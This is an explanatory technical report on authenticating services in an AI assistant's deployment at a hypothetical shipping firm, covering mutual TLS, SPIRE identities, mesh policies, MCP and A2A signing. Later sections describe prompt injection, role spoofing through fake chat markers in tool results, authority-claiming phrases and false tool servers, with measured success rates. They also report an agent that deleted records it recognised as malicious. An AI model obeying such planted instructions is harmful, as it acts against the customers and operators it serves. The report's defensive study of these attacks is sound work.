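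1. The gateway opens a connection, and the two programs exchange random numbers and temporary public keys. From these they derive secret keys for this connection alone.
2. The server sends its certificate and asks for the gateway's. It also uses its private key to sign a digest of the exchange so far.
3. The gateway checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that it names the inference server. It then checks the server's signature with the public key in the certificate.
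4. The gateway sends its own certificate and signs the exchange in the same way.
5. The server makes the same checks on the gateway. If they succeed, the gateway sends its question over the encrypted connection.

The signatures are necessary because anyone can copy a certificate. Only the holder of the private key can sign the exchange, and an old signature cannot be reused because each exchange contains new random numbers.

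| | Gateway | Inference server |
|---|---|---|
| Presents | Its certificate and a fresh signature | Its certificate and a fresh signature |
| Checks | The server's name, expiry date, authority and signature | The gateway's name, expiry date, authority and signature |
| Learns | It has reached a program with the inference server's key | The caller has the gateway's key |
| Doesn't learn | Which model the server has loaded | Which customer wrote the message |

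These checks happen once per connection, which may then carry many requests. Authenticating every request would be ideal but would slow applications too much, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (2023). Operators therefore limit how long a connection can last. The limit is usually the lifetime of the certificate, but it can be as short as 15 to 30 minutes.

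### How a program gets its identity

If an engineer made a key for the planner and copied it to the right machine, the company would have to protect that key and remember to replace it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard that avoids this, and its developers built the SPIRE software to implement it. According to SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), SPIRE inspects a running program and derives the program's identity from what it finds.

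A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address. The planner's could be spiffe://tarnside.example/planner, where the first part names the organisation or environment and the second names the service. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a service obtains a certificate for such a name. At Tarnside, the process would work like this:

1. An engineer registers the planner with the SPIRE server, the central program that signs certificates. The entry gives the planner's identity to any process in the "assistant" namespace that runs under the Kubernetes account "planner".
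2. A SPIRE agent starts on the machine and proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the agent sends an identity document that Amazon issued for that machine, and the server asks Amazon to confirm it.
3. The server gives the agent a certificate of its own and the entries that apply to its machine. The agent then obtains signed certificates for those entries.
4. The planner starts and asks the agent for its identity. It doesn't need a password to ask.
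5. The agent asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up the process's namespace and Kubernetes account.
6. If these match the entry, the agent gives the planner its certificate and private key, along with the root certificates it needs to check other services.

The visitor's laptop has no agent, so it can't get a certificate. A hijacked shipment-lookup tool could request one from the agent on its machine, but the certificate would identify it only as the shipment-lookup tool.

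A careless entry can undermine this. If the entry named only the namespace, every program in "assistant" could receive the planner's identity. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives a stricter example in which the program must also come from a particular container image.

SPIRE also doesn't protect against one program stealing another's key. SPIFFE relies on the machine to isolate programs well enough to prevent this, and leaves the method to the operator. SPIRE would also give the inference server's identity to any code the server loaded from a pickle file.

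### Renewing and withdrawing certificates

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default lifetime of one hour for a service's certificate and 24 hours for the key that signs it. The agent replaces each certificate before it expires, so nobody at Tarnside has to renew certificates by hand.

A short certificate lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. Suppose the planner receives a certificate at 10:00 that expires at 11:00, and a thief copies it with its private key at 10:20. The thief can open new connections until 11:00. If the server allows connections to last 30 minutes, one opened at 10:59 could continue until 11:29. Deleting the planner's registration entry at 10:25 would stop SPIRE from issuing another certificate, but wouldn't cancel the stolen one.

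This protection fails if the intruder still controls the planner, because they can keep asking the agent for new certificates. The engineers then have to remove the intruder or delete the entry.

Somebody who steals the signing key can create a false certificate for any service. Tarnside's programs will accept these certificates until they stop trusting the key, which by default could take a day or more. *github spiffe/spire v1.11.0*, a copy of SPIRE's release notes, lists support for replacing the key early and revoking the old one. Defakto sells identity software, and its *signing key rotation* explains how this works in its own product. An operator marks the key as tainted, and the agents replace every certificate it signed. Each agent connection first waits a random time of up to 60 seconds, so that thousands of services don't all request a certificate at once.

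### Adding mutual TLS without changing the programs

The planner, the booking tool and vLLM would each need extra code to collect and use these certificates. A service mesh avoids this by putting the code in separate proxies. In the most common design, the mesh adds a proxy called a sidecar to every pod. When the planner sends an unencrypted request, its sidecar intercepts the request and opens a mutual TLS connection to the inference server's sidecar, which decrypts the request and passes it to vLLM inside the pod.

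As Vega explains, a proxy can collect a program's certificate from SPIRE and make the program's connections for it. The mesh also has a control plane, a central program that sends the proxies their rules, so Tarnside can change a rule in one place for every service.

Newer meshes use one shared agent per machine instead of a proxy in every pod. *Performance Comparison of Service Mesh Frameworks* (Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues, 2024) tested two of these, Istio Ambient and Cilium, alongside two sidecar meshes. It found that Cilium neither encrypted nor authenticated traffic between pods on the same machine, even with mutual TLS turned on. The Cilium developers chose this design, which makes local traffic faster. But if Tarnside's planner and lookup tool shared a machine, a company relying on Cilium's encryption might wrongly assume that it covered traffic between them.

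A mesh also fails if a caller can bypass it. NIST says the program enforcing the rules should be impossible to bypass. Tarnside's engineers can test this by sending vLLM a plain request from a pod without a certificate. The request should fail.

### What a valid certificate doesn't settle

Once every service has a certificate, Tarnside still has to decide what each may do. According to Vega, SPIFFE and SPIRE deliberately do not manage access rights. For this reason, an earlier NIST publication by Chandramouli, Butcher and Chetal (2021) treats mutual authentication and access control as separate requirements.

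Mostafaei and Van Liempd (2026), in *Meshlib*, give an example of what goes wrong when services are authenticated but their actions aren't limited. A login service legitimately requests an account record from the user-management service, which can also create accounts through another path on the same port. An intruder who takes over the login service could use its valid identity to create an account for themselves and come back later. A rule that only restricts which services may connect would allow both requests.

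Tarnside has the same problem with vLLM, which accepts prompts and weight updates on one port. If the rule lets the planner make any request there, an intruder inside the planner can also replace the model.

The rule must therefore name the path. A sample policy from NIST lets one service call another only on port 443, only to read data, and only at the path "/public". Tarnside's equivalent would let the planner send requests to /v1/chat/completions and nowhere else on the inference server.

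The table sets out what Tarnside's services may do. It denies by default, meaning that the mesh rejects any request the table doesn't allow.

| Caller | Ask for predictions | Load a model or adapter | Push weights | Read model storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Yes | No | No | No |
| Task planner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Booking, lookup and billing tools | No | No | No | No |
| Storage initializer | No | No | No | Production model only |
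| Inference server | No | No | No | No |
| Release service | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training job | No | No | No | Base model only |
| Any other caller | No | No | No | No |

The release service is a small program that checks a model's signature, tells the inference server to load the model, and sends a few test prompts. Engineers ask it to make changes instead of calling the management interface from their own laptops, so there is only one program to guard and one log to read.

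Tarnside doesn't let anyone push weights to the servers that answer customers, because it doesn't use reinforcement learning on them. A company that does use reinforcement learning could let its trainer update the training servers and still block updates to the ones that answer customers.

The inference server doesn't need to read the bucket, since the storage initializer has already copied the files to local disk. Blocking its access is difficult because KServe runs both programs in the same pod and Kubernetes assigns accounts to whole pods, so a rule allowing the account to read the bucket applies to both. SPIRE can distinguish the programs by their container images, but this only helps if the storage service accepts SPIRE's identities.

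Write access to the bucket needs its own list, with only the upload script on it.

### Broad permissions on Vertex AI

In *ModeLeak* (2024), Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 describes two flaws it found in Google's Vertex AI, which show how much damage a genuine account can do when it has too many permissions.

The first concerned custom jobs, which run a customer's own code to train or tune a model. Google ran each job under a Google-managed account called a service agent. Code inside the job could obtain the account's credentials, which gave far more access than a training job needs. The account could create, read, change and delete any storage bucket in the customer's project, and read every table in the project's data warehouse.

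Anyone whose only permission was to create custom jobs could therefore use all of these. If Tarnside had kept its models on the platform, a contractor trusted only to start training runs could have overwritten the production model.

For the second flaw, the researchers deployed a model that gave them control of its container. The container's account had only read access, and their attempts to create, change or delete anything failed. But they used it to download the images of all the other models deployed in their test project, including some on a different cluster.

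They also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google's web console had disabled the export button for these models, but a program with the account's credentials could still read the adapter files from their buckets.

mTLS would not have stopped either attack, because each request came from a real Google account using its real permissions. A tuning job needs to read its own data and write one new model, and a deployed model needs to read its own files. Limiting the accounts to that would have stopped the researchers from reaching anything else.

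Google fixed both flaws, but Unit 42's later attack through predictable bucket names again gave access to models from other deployments.

### An isolated network or a check on every connection

Developers of inference software and writers of security guidance disagree about where to put the main barrier. vLLM's developers put it around the network and leave traffic between workers unprotected by default. Red Hat trace this approach to PyTorch and say it heavily emphasises performance. Red Hat's own products restrict the machines running vLLM to an isolated network by default.

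This approach is also simpler. A firewall rule has no certificate to expire, whereas services using SPIRE's default settings could start to lose contact with each other within an hour of the SPIRE server failing. Running several copies of that server reduces the risk but gives a small company more to maintain.

NIST recommends a zero-trust architecture, in which no service is trusted merely because of its place on the network, and tells designers to assume that an attacker is already inside. ShadowMQ supports this advice, because an attacker could run code on an inference server by sending one message from any machine on the network. NIST also notes that Kubernetes keeps moving programs between machines, so operators who rely on network addresses have to keep rewriting their rules.

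The two sides are closer than this suggests. NIST advises companies to add identity checks to their existing network rules, and expects the combination to work better than either alone. vLLM's developers recommend putting a proxy with its own authentication in front of the model server. The two sides still disagree mostly about traffic between workers, where the overhead of a check matters most.

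### What the checks cost

Bremler Barr and colleagues first measured mutual TLS without a mesh by building it into their test programs. It increased the 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, by at most 3%, but it increased processor and memory use by up to 100%. They then let each mesh handle the encryption.

| Mesh | Where the proxy runs | Increase in 99th-percentile response time | Extra processor cores for the caller |
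|---|---|---|---|
| Istio | In each pod | 166% | 0.74 |
| Cilium | On each machine | 99% | 0.10 |
| Linkerd | In each pod | 33% | 0.22 |
| Istio Ambient | On each machine | 8% | 0.23 |

The last column comes from a test between machines at 3,200 requests per second. The percentages look large partly because the test server was fast, responding in 0.22 seconds without a mesh.

The researchers traced much of Istio's delay to work that its proxies do by default, such as reading each web request, and little of it to encryption. Mostafaei and Van Liempd found the same in Cilium. When its proxy had to read requests, response times and processor use roughly tripled, and reading the requests caused 62% to 77% of the added delay.

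Reading requests is the slow part of a proxy's work, but the proxy has to do it to see which path a request is for and keep the planner away from the weight-update endpoint. Mostafaei and Van Liempd's system, Meshlib, moves the check into the receiving program, which has to read the request anyway. It was faster than Istio, Linkerd and ordinary Cilium while enforcing 126 rules across 37 services. But it is a prototype for Java programs, tested on one machine, so Tarnside couldn't use it with vLLM today.

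The delay hardly matters for Tarnside. *MANATEE* (2026), which tested meshes for mobile-network software, found that Istio's sidecars made requests 60% to 75% slower than no mesh, but added well under a millisecond. A customer's request to move a crate sets off about five internal calls, so a similar mesh would add less than 5 milliseconds to a reply that the model takes seconds to write. A company handling thousands of requests per second should run its own test, because Bremler Barr and colleagues found that the differences between meshes grew with the load.

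### Why traffic between graphics processors bypasses the mesh

Workers that share a model talk to each other far more often than services do. Suppose engineers split each layer of an 80-layer model across several processors, which exchange results twice per layer. That makes 160 exchanges for every token. If a proxy added only 0.1 milliseconds to each, a 200-token answer would take 3.2 seconds longer:

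200 × 160 × 0.1 ms = 3,200 ms

Tarnside splits its model by layers instead, so its two machines pass results across once per token. The same proxy would add only 0.02 seconds to the answer.

A proxy often can't intercept these messages. Graphics processors in one machine can use NVLink, a direct connection that doesn't carry ordinary network traffic. Between machines, many systems use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card writes straight into another machine's memory. The data bypasses the part of the operating system where a mesh's proxy would intercept it.

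The hardware has to protect this traffic instead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 processors leave NVLink traffic unencrypted even in their protected mode, so a secure system has to send the data through the host machine. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink traffic.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a machine with eight of the newer processors to run the same models with the protected mode on and off. The protected mode reduced a well-configured server's throughput by about 1.5% with four processors and about 3% with eight. It reduced throughput by 30% to 40% in poor configurations and by 10% to 13% in training.

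These results weaken the argument that encryption is too slow for workers, at least within one new and carefully configured machine. They don't settle the question for Tarnside, which runs its model on two machines, because Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and they assumed the protected mode was secure and tested only its speed.

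Tarnside should use both approaches. It can require mutual TLS for the gateway, the planner, the tools and the management interface, where it adds very little delay. Its two model machines can share an isolated network with nothing else on it. Authenticating them to each other would add little security, since an intruder on one machine would have that machine's certificate. A company with dozens of models should give each group of workers its own network, so that a compromised worker can't reach the other groups.

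### Stolen tokens, early decryption and captured services

A bearer token is a piece of text that gives access to anyone who presents it. vLLM's API key is one, and SPIRE can issue another kind, called a JWT, that contains a service's identity. Mutual TLS stops outsiders from reading a token as it crosses the network, but anyone who finds the token in a log file or a stolen backup can use it from any machine that can connect to the service.

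SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible because their private keys are never sent with a request. SPIRE's tokens expire after five minutes by default, which limits the damage if one is stolen, whereas vLLM's API key works until someone changes it.

Sometimes a company needs tokens because a proxy sits between two services. Suppose Tarnside puts a load balancer in front of several inference servers, and the load balancer reads each request to choose a server. To read the planner's requests, it has to end the planner's encrypted connection and open a new one to the chosen server. That server then receives the load balancer's certificate, regardless of who sent the request.

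The load balancer could add the planner's name to the request, but the server would have no way to verify it. If the second connection is unencrypted, anyone on that part of the network could also change the name or the prompt. Tarnside should encrypt both connections and have the load balancer enforce the table, since it is the last program to receive the planner's certificate. The inference servers should refuse every other caller, because anyone who connected to them directly would bypass those checks.

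Mutual TLS can't detect a compromised service, because the service's certificate remains valid. The table would stop an intruder who had taken over the planner from loading a model or reading the bucket. But the planner's job includes changing bookings, and the booking tool can't use a certificate to check whether a customer asked for a particular change.

### What NIST recommends

NIST makes five recommendations for the checks that a company should run while its services are working:

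1. Encrypt every connection between services, even when both are in the same building.
2. Give each service a short-lived identity that others can verify, and check it on each connection and regularly afterwards.
3. Use those identities to enforce detailed rules about what each service may do.
4. Authenticate the people who use the system, and have each service along the way verify a signed token that identifies the user.
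5. Check that this user may act on the particular data or resource in the request.

NIST names SPIFFE as one source of identities for the second recommendation. Tarnside's certificates and table would cover the first three recommendations for its ordinary services, but not the last two, which require the booking tool to identify the customer making the request and check whether the crate belongs to that customer.

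The publication is advice, and a private company such as Tarnside has no general duty to follow it. Some other security rules are binding, such as the payment-card industry's standard, PCI DSS, which businesses that take card payments must meet under their contracts. NIST cites that standard as a reason why companies can't drop their network rules altogether. If Tarnside takes cards, it may have to keep a firewall around its payment systems however well its services authenticate each other.

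None of the five recommendations covers the integrity of a model's files. An inference server could follow all of them and still load the old version 7, which gives dangerous advice about lithium batteries.

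## Impersonating a task planner

Tarnside's booking tool changes real bookings when the task planner orders it to, so an attacker who gets a false order accepted can change bookings without replacing the model or breaking into the tool. The attacker can pose as the planner on the network, plant text that seems to come from somebody with authority, or get the planner to send its work to a program the attacker controls.

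### What a planner sends

Many planners are agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for groups of agents, calls such a planner an orchestrator. The orchestrator splits a request into steps, chooses the most suitable worker for each one and records progress.

When a customer asks Tarnside to put a crate on Friday's boat, the planner sends the booking tool an order with the crate's number and the new sailing. The order contains no evidence that the customer asked for the change. The tool relies on the planner to send only changes that customers requested, and the planner may move any crate for any customer. An attacker who can forge these orders therefore has more power than one who has stolen a customer's password.

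The booking tool is an ordinary program that reads fixed fields. If Tarnside replaced it with an agent, the agent would read the planner's order as text, alongside other text such as emails and web pages, and would have to work out which text to obey.

| Attack | What mutual TLS stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A network caller poses as the planner | Callers without the planner's private key | Stolen keys, and machines on the route that decrypt the traffic |
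| Text claims the planner's or user's authority | Nothing, because the text arrives over a genuine connection | The whole attack |
| A false agent or tool server receives the planner's work | Servers that can't prove they own the name the planner asked for | Servers with a valid certificate for their own name |

### Changing messages on the way

An attacker can't pose as the planner from a visitor's laptop if the booking tool requires the planner's certificate, but they might alter the planner's genuine messages. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) calls this an agent-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker rewrites the messages between one victim agent and the others without taking over any of them.

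*To trust or not to trust* (2025) used a version of the attack meant to make the whole system refuse its task, and measured success by the share of queries refused. At Tarnside, an attacker could do this by rewriting the lookup tool's results until the planner refused customers' requests.

In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025), the attacker spreads the tampering over several rounds. The researchers trained a language model to choose an overall goal that suits the system's task, then a smaller goal for each round, to guide the changes to the intercepted messages. They generated training examples by searching many possible sequences of steps, then trained the model to prefer the better step at each point.

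These experiments assume that the attacker can already read and change messages, so they can't show how easily someone could gain that access. Mutual TLS prevents an attacker from reading or changing messages on a direct connection, but not at a load balancer or message broker that decrypts the traffic between two agents.

*MIRROR* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that belong to different organisations. Digital signatures from sender to recipient would solve it, but every agent framework would then have to store and replace private keys, which the researchers consider a poor fit for software that tends to leak its context. They propose sending copies of a message by several routes and comparing them, which needs no certificates. The routes must be independent, because an attacker who controls a machine they all share can change every copy. The method also does not protect against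 a compromised agent. Tarnside already issues keys to its services, so signatures would suit it better.

### Impersonation by wording

Much of the research on agents concerns the text they read, not the connections that carry it. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers published between 2023 and 2025. About 66% dealt with attacks through a model's input, such as hidden instructions, and attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 3.9 to one.

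In *TAMAS*, "impersonation" means adding a phrase such as "As requested by the admin..." to a harmful prompt. This involves no stolen key or forged network identity, so mutual TLS would make no difference.

The researchers wrote ten impersonation tests for each of five fields: education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each field had a team of four agents with simulated tools for its work. The researchers ran the tests with ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. They used another language model and checked which tools the agents had called to decide whether the agents had carried out the harmful task. The table shows results for three arrangements in AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents.

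| Arrangement | Mean success over ten models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner directs the others | 78% | 44% | 90% |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 80% | 40% | 98% |
| Each agent chooses who goes next | 82% | 52% | 94% |

Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the high rates largely to agents prioritising apparent authority. Their main results don't establish this, because those results don't include the same harmful requests without the added phrase. The agents often carried out openly harmful requests in other tests too. One recognised that an order to delete all quiz records might be malicious, then deleted them anyway. The models are also old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave.

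*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and included the kind of comparison that *TAMAS* lacks. Role spoofing is an attack that disguises text from another source as a message from the user. A model receives the whole conversation as one stream, and the chat template inserts special markers to separate the messages and label their senders. Message content can't contain a genuine marker, but an attacker can type ordinary text that looks like one. The researchers put such text, followed by a fake user request, into tool results returned to the model.

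Their first test used office tasks from AgentDojo, a public collection of tests for hidden instructions. They gave each model the same malicious instructions in two ways, as genuine user messages and as fake ones inside a tool's result.

| Model | Followed when the user sent it | Followed when a tool's result contained it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
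| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Claude Opus 5 followed fewer than a third of the fake messages, but it followed genuine ones no more often. Its low rate therefore reflects caution about the instructions rather than an ability to spot the impostor. The two Claude models with a clear gap between the two rates were somewhat better at telling the sources apart.

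The second test used harmless tasks, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar, so that refusals wouldn't hide the effect. The user asked for one task, and a tool's result contained a fake request for another. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). In AgentDojo, the attacker could insert any characters, but a real tool could remove or alter text that resembles a marker, which would make the attack harder.

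These tests involved fake users, not fake planners, but the same weakness could affect a worker agent that receives the planner's orders as user messages. It could also affect Tarnside's planner, which reads shipping notes written by outsiders.

### Why training helps only partly

Edelman and colleagues found that models infer who sent a passage from its style and from anything that looks like a marker, in proportions that vary by model. In their tests, fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash but misleading style hardly ever did, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading style.

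They then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that both tricks had fooled completely. One copy learned to resist misleading style and handled new examples of that trick well. Its accuracy on some kinds of fake marker also rose, but to 36.2% at most, and it still failed on imitations of Qwen's own format. The other learned to resist fake markers but became no better at resisting misleading style.

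Their proposed defence uses the fact that the inference server knows who really sent each message:

1. The developers build artificial conversations from random text, so that the wording gives no clue to the sender.
2. They record the numbers the model computes internally as it reads, and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from those numbers whether each token came from a tool.
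3. When the model is in use, the server runs the probe on every tool result. If the probe indicates that the model is treating part of the result as a user's message, the server raises an alarm.

The probe separated clean conversations from spoofed ones almost perfectly on tasks and attacks it had not seen in training. Asking the model who sent each passage worked less well, because an attacker could include an instruction to answer falsely. When attacks included that instruction, this method detected almost none of them on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

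Tarnside could use a probe only on the model it runs itself, because the outside provider that handles overflow traffic returns just text. The probe also misses hostile instructions that don't pose as a user's message.

### False agents and tool servers

An attacker can also wait for the planner to call them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard that lets an AI program, such as a planner, ask an outside server which tools it offers and then call them. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that the program usually accepts the server's list of tools without checking it. TLS confirms that the planner has reached the address it asked for, but an attacker can obtain a valid certificate for their own address.

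Metere describes three attacks on programs that use several tool servers:

- **Name shadowing.** A false server offers a tool with the same name as a genuine one, and the program sends calls to the false one. At Tarnside, a second "change_booking" tool could receive customers' details.
- **Schema drift.** A server describes a harmless tool at first, then changes what the tool does or which data it requests.
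- **Registry poisoning.** The attacker alters the program's stored list of tools, for example through hidden instructions that the model obeys.

A false agent can do considerable harm once it joins a group. *TAMAS* tested an attack in which one agent had malicious instructions to disrupt the others with wrong or nonsensical output. The attack succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases in AutoGen, depending on the model and arrangement.

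### Signed agent descriptions

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out an open standard for communication between agents from different developers. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file listing its name, skills and network address, at a standard web address. If an attacker replaces a shipping partner's card, Tarnside's planner could send its requests, and possibly customers' data, to the attacker's agent.

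A2A 1.0 lets the publisher sign the card. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, explains how the signature works. Combined with a rule about whom to trust, the check would run like this at Tarnside:

1. The planner downloads the partner's card and its signature.
2. It arranges the card's contents in a fixed order with standard spacing, so that harmless differences in layout don't change the digest.
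3. It reads which key signed the card and the address where the publisher keeps its public keys.
4. It confirms that this address is one Tarnside has approved for the partner, then downloads the key.
5. It checks the signature and rejects the card if the check fails.

Without the approval in step 4, an attacker could sign a false card and point to their own keys. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says more generally that the operator has to decide which signers to accept, where to get their keys, and what to do when someone revokes a key.

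Under A2A, publishers may sign cards, and clients should verify any signature they find. If a client also accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can remove the signature. Tarnside should therefore require signed cards from any partner that has agreed to sign them. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *card signing*.

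A card with a valid signature can still be unsafe for a model to read. Tyk's *A2A security* warns that an agent's description or list of skills can contain hidden instructions for the model that reads it. Tarnside's software would avoid this risk if it chose partners from an approved list without showing their descriptions to the planner's model.

Use of the standard seems to be at an early stage. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that publish an Agent Card, but a client following the standard could read the cards of only ten. At most ten therefore offered a signature that such a client could check.

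### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

MCP's authorization rules help a tool server decide whether to accept a caller. They use OAuth 2.1, a standard that gives a program limited access to a service without giving it the user's password. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification assigns the work to three parties: the client, the tool server, and an authorization server that issues access tokens. Suppose Tarnside's planner wants to book space through a shipping line's MCP server:

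1. The planner asks the authorization server for a token and names the shipping line's server as the place where it will use it.
2. The authorization server asks a user for approval if necessary, then issues a short-lived token for that server alone.
3. The planner sends the token with its request.
4. The shipping line's server checks that the token is valid and was meant for it.

The last check stops a dishonest tool server from taking a token it has received and using it at the shipping line. It doesn't help the planner detect a dishonest server, which can run the whole procedure correctly and still return false results.

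Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), including in the July 2026 revision (WorkOS, 2026). Developers who use it must name the intended server when they request a token and check tokens on arrival, but WorkOS says many still skip these steps. Under an earlier edition of the specification, servers reached over the web should use the authorization scheme, while local tool programs should take their credentials from the machine's settings.

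### Attested tool-server admission

MCP doesn't check whether an organisation has approved a particular tool server, and Metere's proposal adds that check. The proposal began when he wanted his company's agent, Enclawed, to use Google's Gmail server without gaining access to a tool that could delete every message.

Under the proposal, a tool server publishes a short signed document called a clearance assertion. It identifies the server and gives the highest sensitivity of data the server may handle, on a scale such as public, internal and confidential. Before using the server, the planner's software makes these checks:

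1. The document is for an MCP server and has a signature.
2. The signer is on the operator's own list of trusted signers, and the signer's key hasn't expired.
3. The operator allows that signer to approve servers at the stated level.
4. The signature matches the document.
5. The level is high enough for the data the planner will send.
6. If the document lists permitted addresses, the server is at one of them.

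The software then consults a list of approved tools for that server and blocks every other tool, whatever the server offers. From these parts, Metere derives four guarantees:

- **Server admission.** The software never treats a server as admitted if any of the checks fails.
- **Tool permission.** It never calls a tool that the operator hasn't approved for that server.
- **Records.** It writes every admission decision to a log that reveals later tampering.
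- **Fixed trust.** Nobody can change the list of trusted signers while the software is running.

The first guarantee has exceptions. Enclawed's open version only warns about a failed check, so a program can continue anyway. Enclawed also skips the server checks for Gmail, the case that inspired the proposal, because Google doesn't publish a clearance assertion, the proposal's main new document. It relies instead on its own signed configuration and the list of approved tools.

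Metere tested 31 disguised tool names and 12 invalid assertions, and the software rejected them all. While preparing the tests, he found and fixed a flaw that let someone reuse a valid assertion at another address. He also had a language model generate 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 false assertions, and the software rejected all of these too. These larger tests add little evidence, because the software accepts only exact names and the model had no key to sign the assertions with. In a live test with Gmail, the software allowed an approved tool and blocked an unapproved one. Metere works for the company that makes the software, and he reports no independent test of it.

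The assertion has no expiry date of its own, and the proposal has no quick way to revoke a signer's stolen key. It also doesn't stop an approved server from misusing an approved tool. For example, a server could change what its "search" tool does but keep the name, which would still be on the list.

Enclawed includes the mechanism in its products, but it was still a proposal for MCP when Metere wrote in June 2026. He suggested that servers could deliver the document either from a standard web address or during MCP's opening handshake. The handshake option may need revising, because Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July revision removed the handshake, but the web address option doesn't depend on it.

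| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Signing an A2A Agent Card | Optional |
| Verifying a card's signature when there is one | Recommended |
| MCP authorization | Optional |
| Naming the intended server and checking tokens, when using MCP authorization | Required |
| Clearance assertions and approved-tool lists for MCP | Proposed |

### A signed task order

An Agent Card's signature covers the agent's description, not the orders that agents send each other later. Tarnside could protect those orders by having the planner sign each one. At 10:00, for example, the planner signs this order with its private key:

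| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Sender | Task planner |
| Recipient | Booking tool |
| Permitted action | Move crate 4471 to Friday's sailing from Rotterdam |
| Expires | 10:02 |
| One-time number | A long random number |

The booking tool checks the signature with the planner's public key. It then confirms that it is the named recipient, that the planner is allowed to order this kind of change, that the order hasn't expired, and that it hasn't already recorded the number. It records the number before changing the booking, so two copies of the order arriving together can't both succeed.

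| Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The visitor's laptop writes an order in the planner's name | Rejected: no valid signature |
| A hijacked lookup tool signs one with its own key | Rejected: not the planner's signature |
| A load balancer changes the crate number | Rejected: the signature no longer matches |
| An attacker sends the order to the billing tool | Rejected: wrong recipient |
| An attacker sends it to the booking tool again at 10:01 | Rejected: number already used |
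| An attacker sends it again at 10:05 | Rejected: expired |
| An attacker delays the original until 10:01 | Accepted |
| An intruder in the planner signs a new order | Accepted |

The expiry time keeps the list of used numbers short. If Tarnside handles 20 orders a minute and each is valid for two minutes, the tool only has to store about 40 numbers. If the tool runs in several copies, they must share the list, or an attacker could send the same order to each copy. The list must also survive a restart.

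A shared HMAC secret would block most of the same forgeries, but it would also let the booking tool create orders. Tarnside can make the planner's private key harder to steal by keeping it in a separate signing service, as AG2 advises for Agent Cards. An intruder who controls the planner could still request signatures from the service, but couldn't copy the key and use it later.

### When the real planner is misled

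Suppose a dishonest supplier writes in a crate's shipping notes that the crate should go to a different warehouse, and makes the text look like a message from the customer. The lookup tool returns the notes, and the planner mistakes the text for the customer's request. It sends the booking tool a correctly signed order with the right recipient, a valid expiry time and a new number. The booking tool accepts the order because the real planner sent it.

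Tarnside could attach a signed token that identifies the customer, as NIST recommends, and have the booking tool check who owns the crate. This would stop the supplier's text from moving other customers' crates, but not this one, because the customer in the conversation owns it.

Before changing an address, the booking tool could send the customer the crate number and new destination, then wait for approval. The tool would have to send this message itself, since a misled planner might describe the change wrongly. Customers would tire of approving every small change, and some would approve without reading.

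A probe for role spoofing might detect the supplier's fake message, but the supplier could avoid detection by planting a false claim instead. If the supplier wrote in the notes that the original warehouse had flooded, the planner might redirect the crate even though no one had impersonated the customer.
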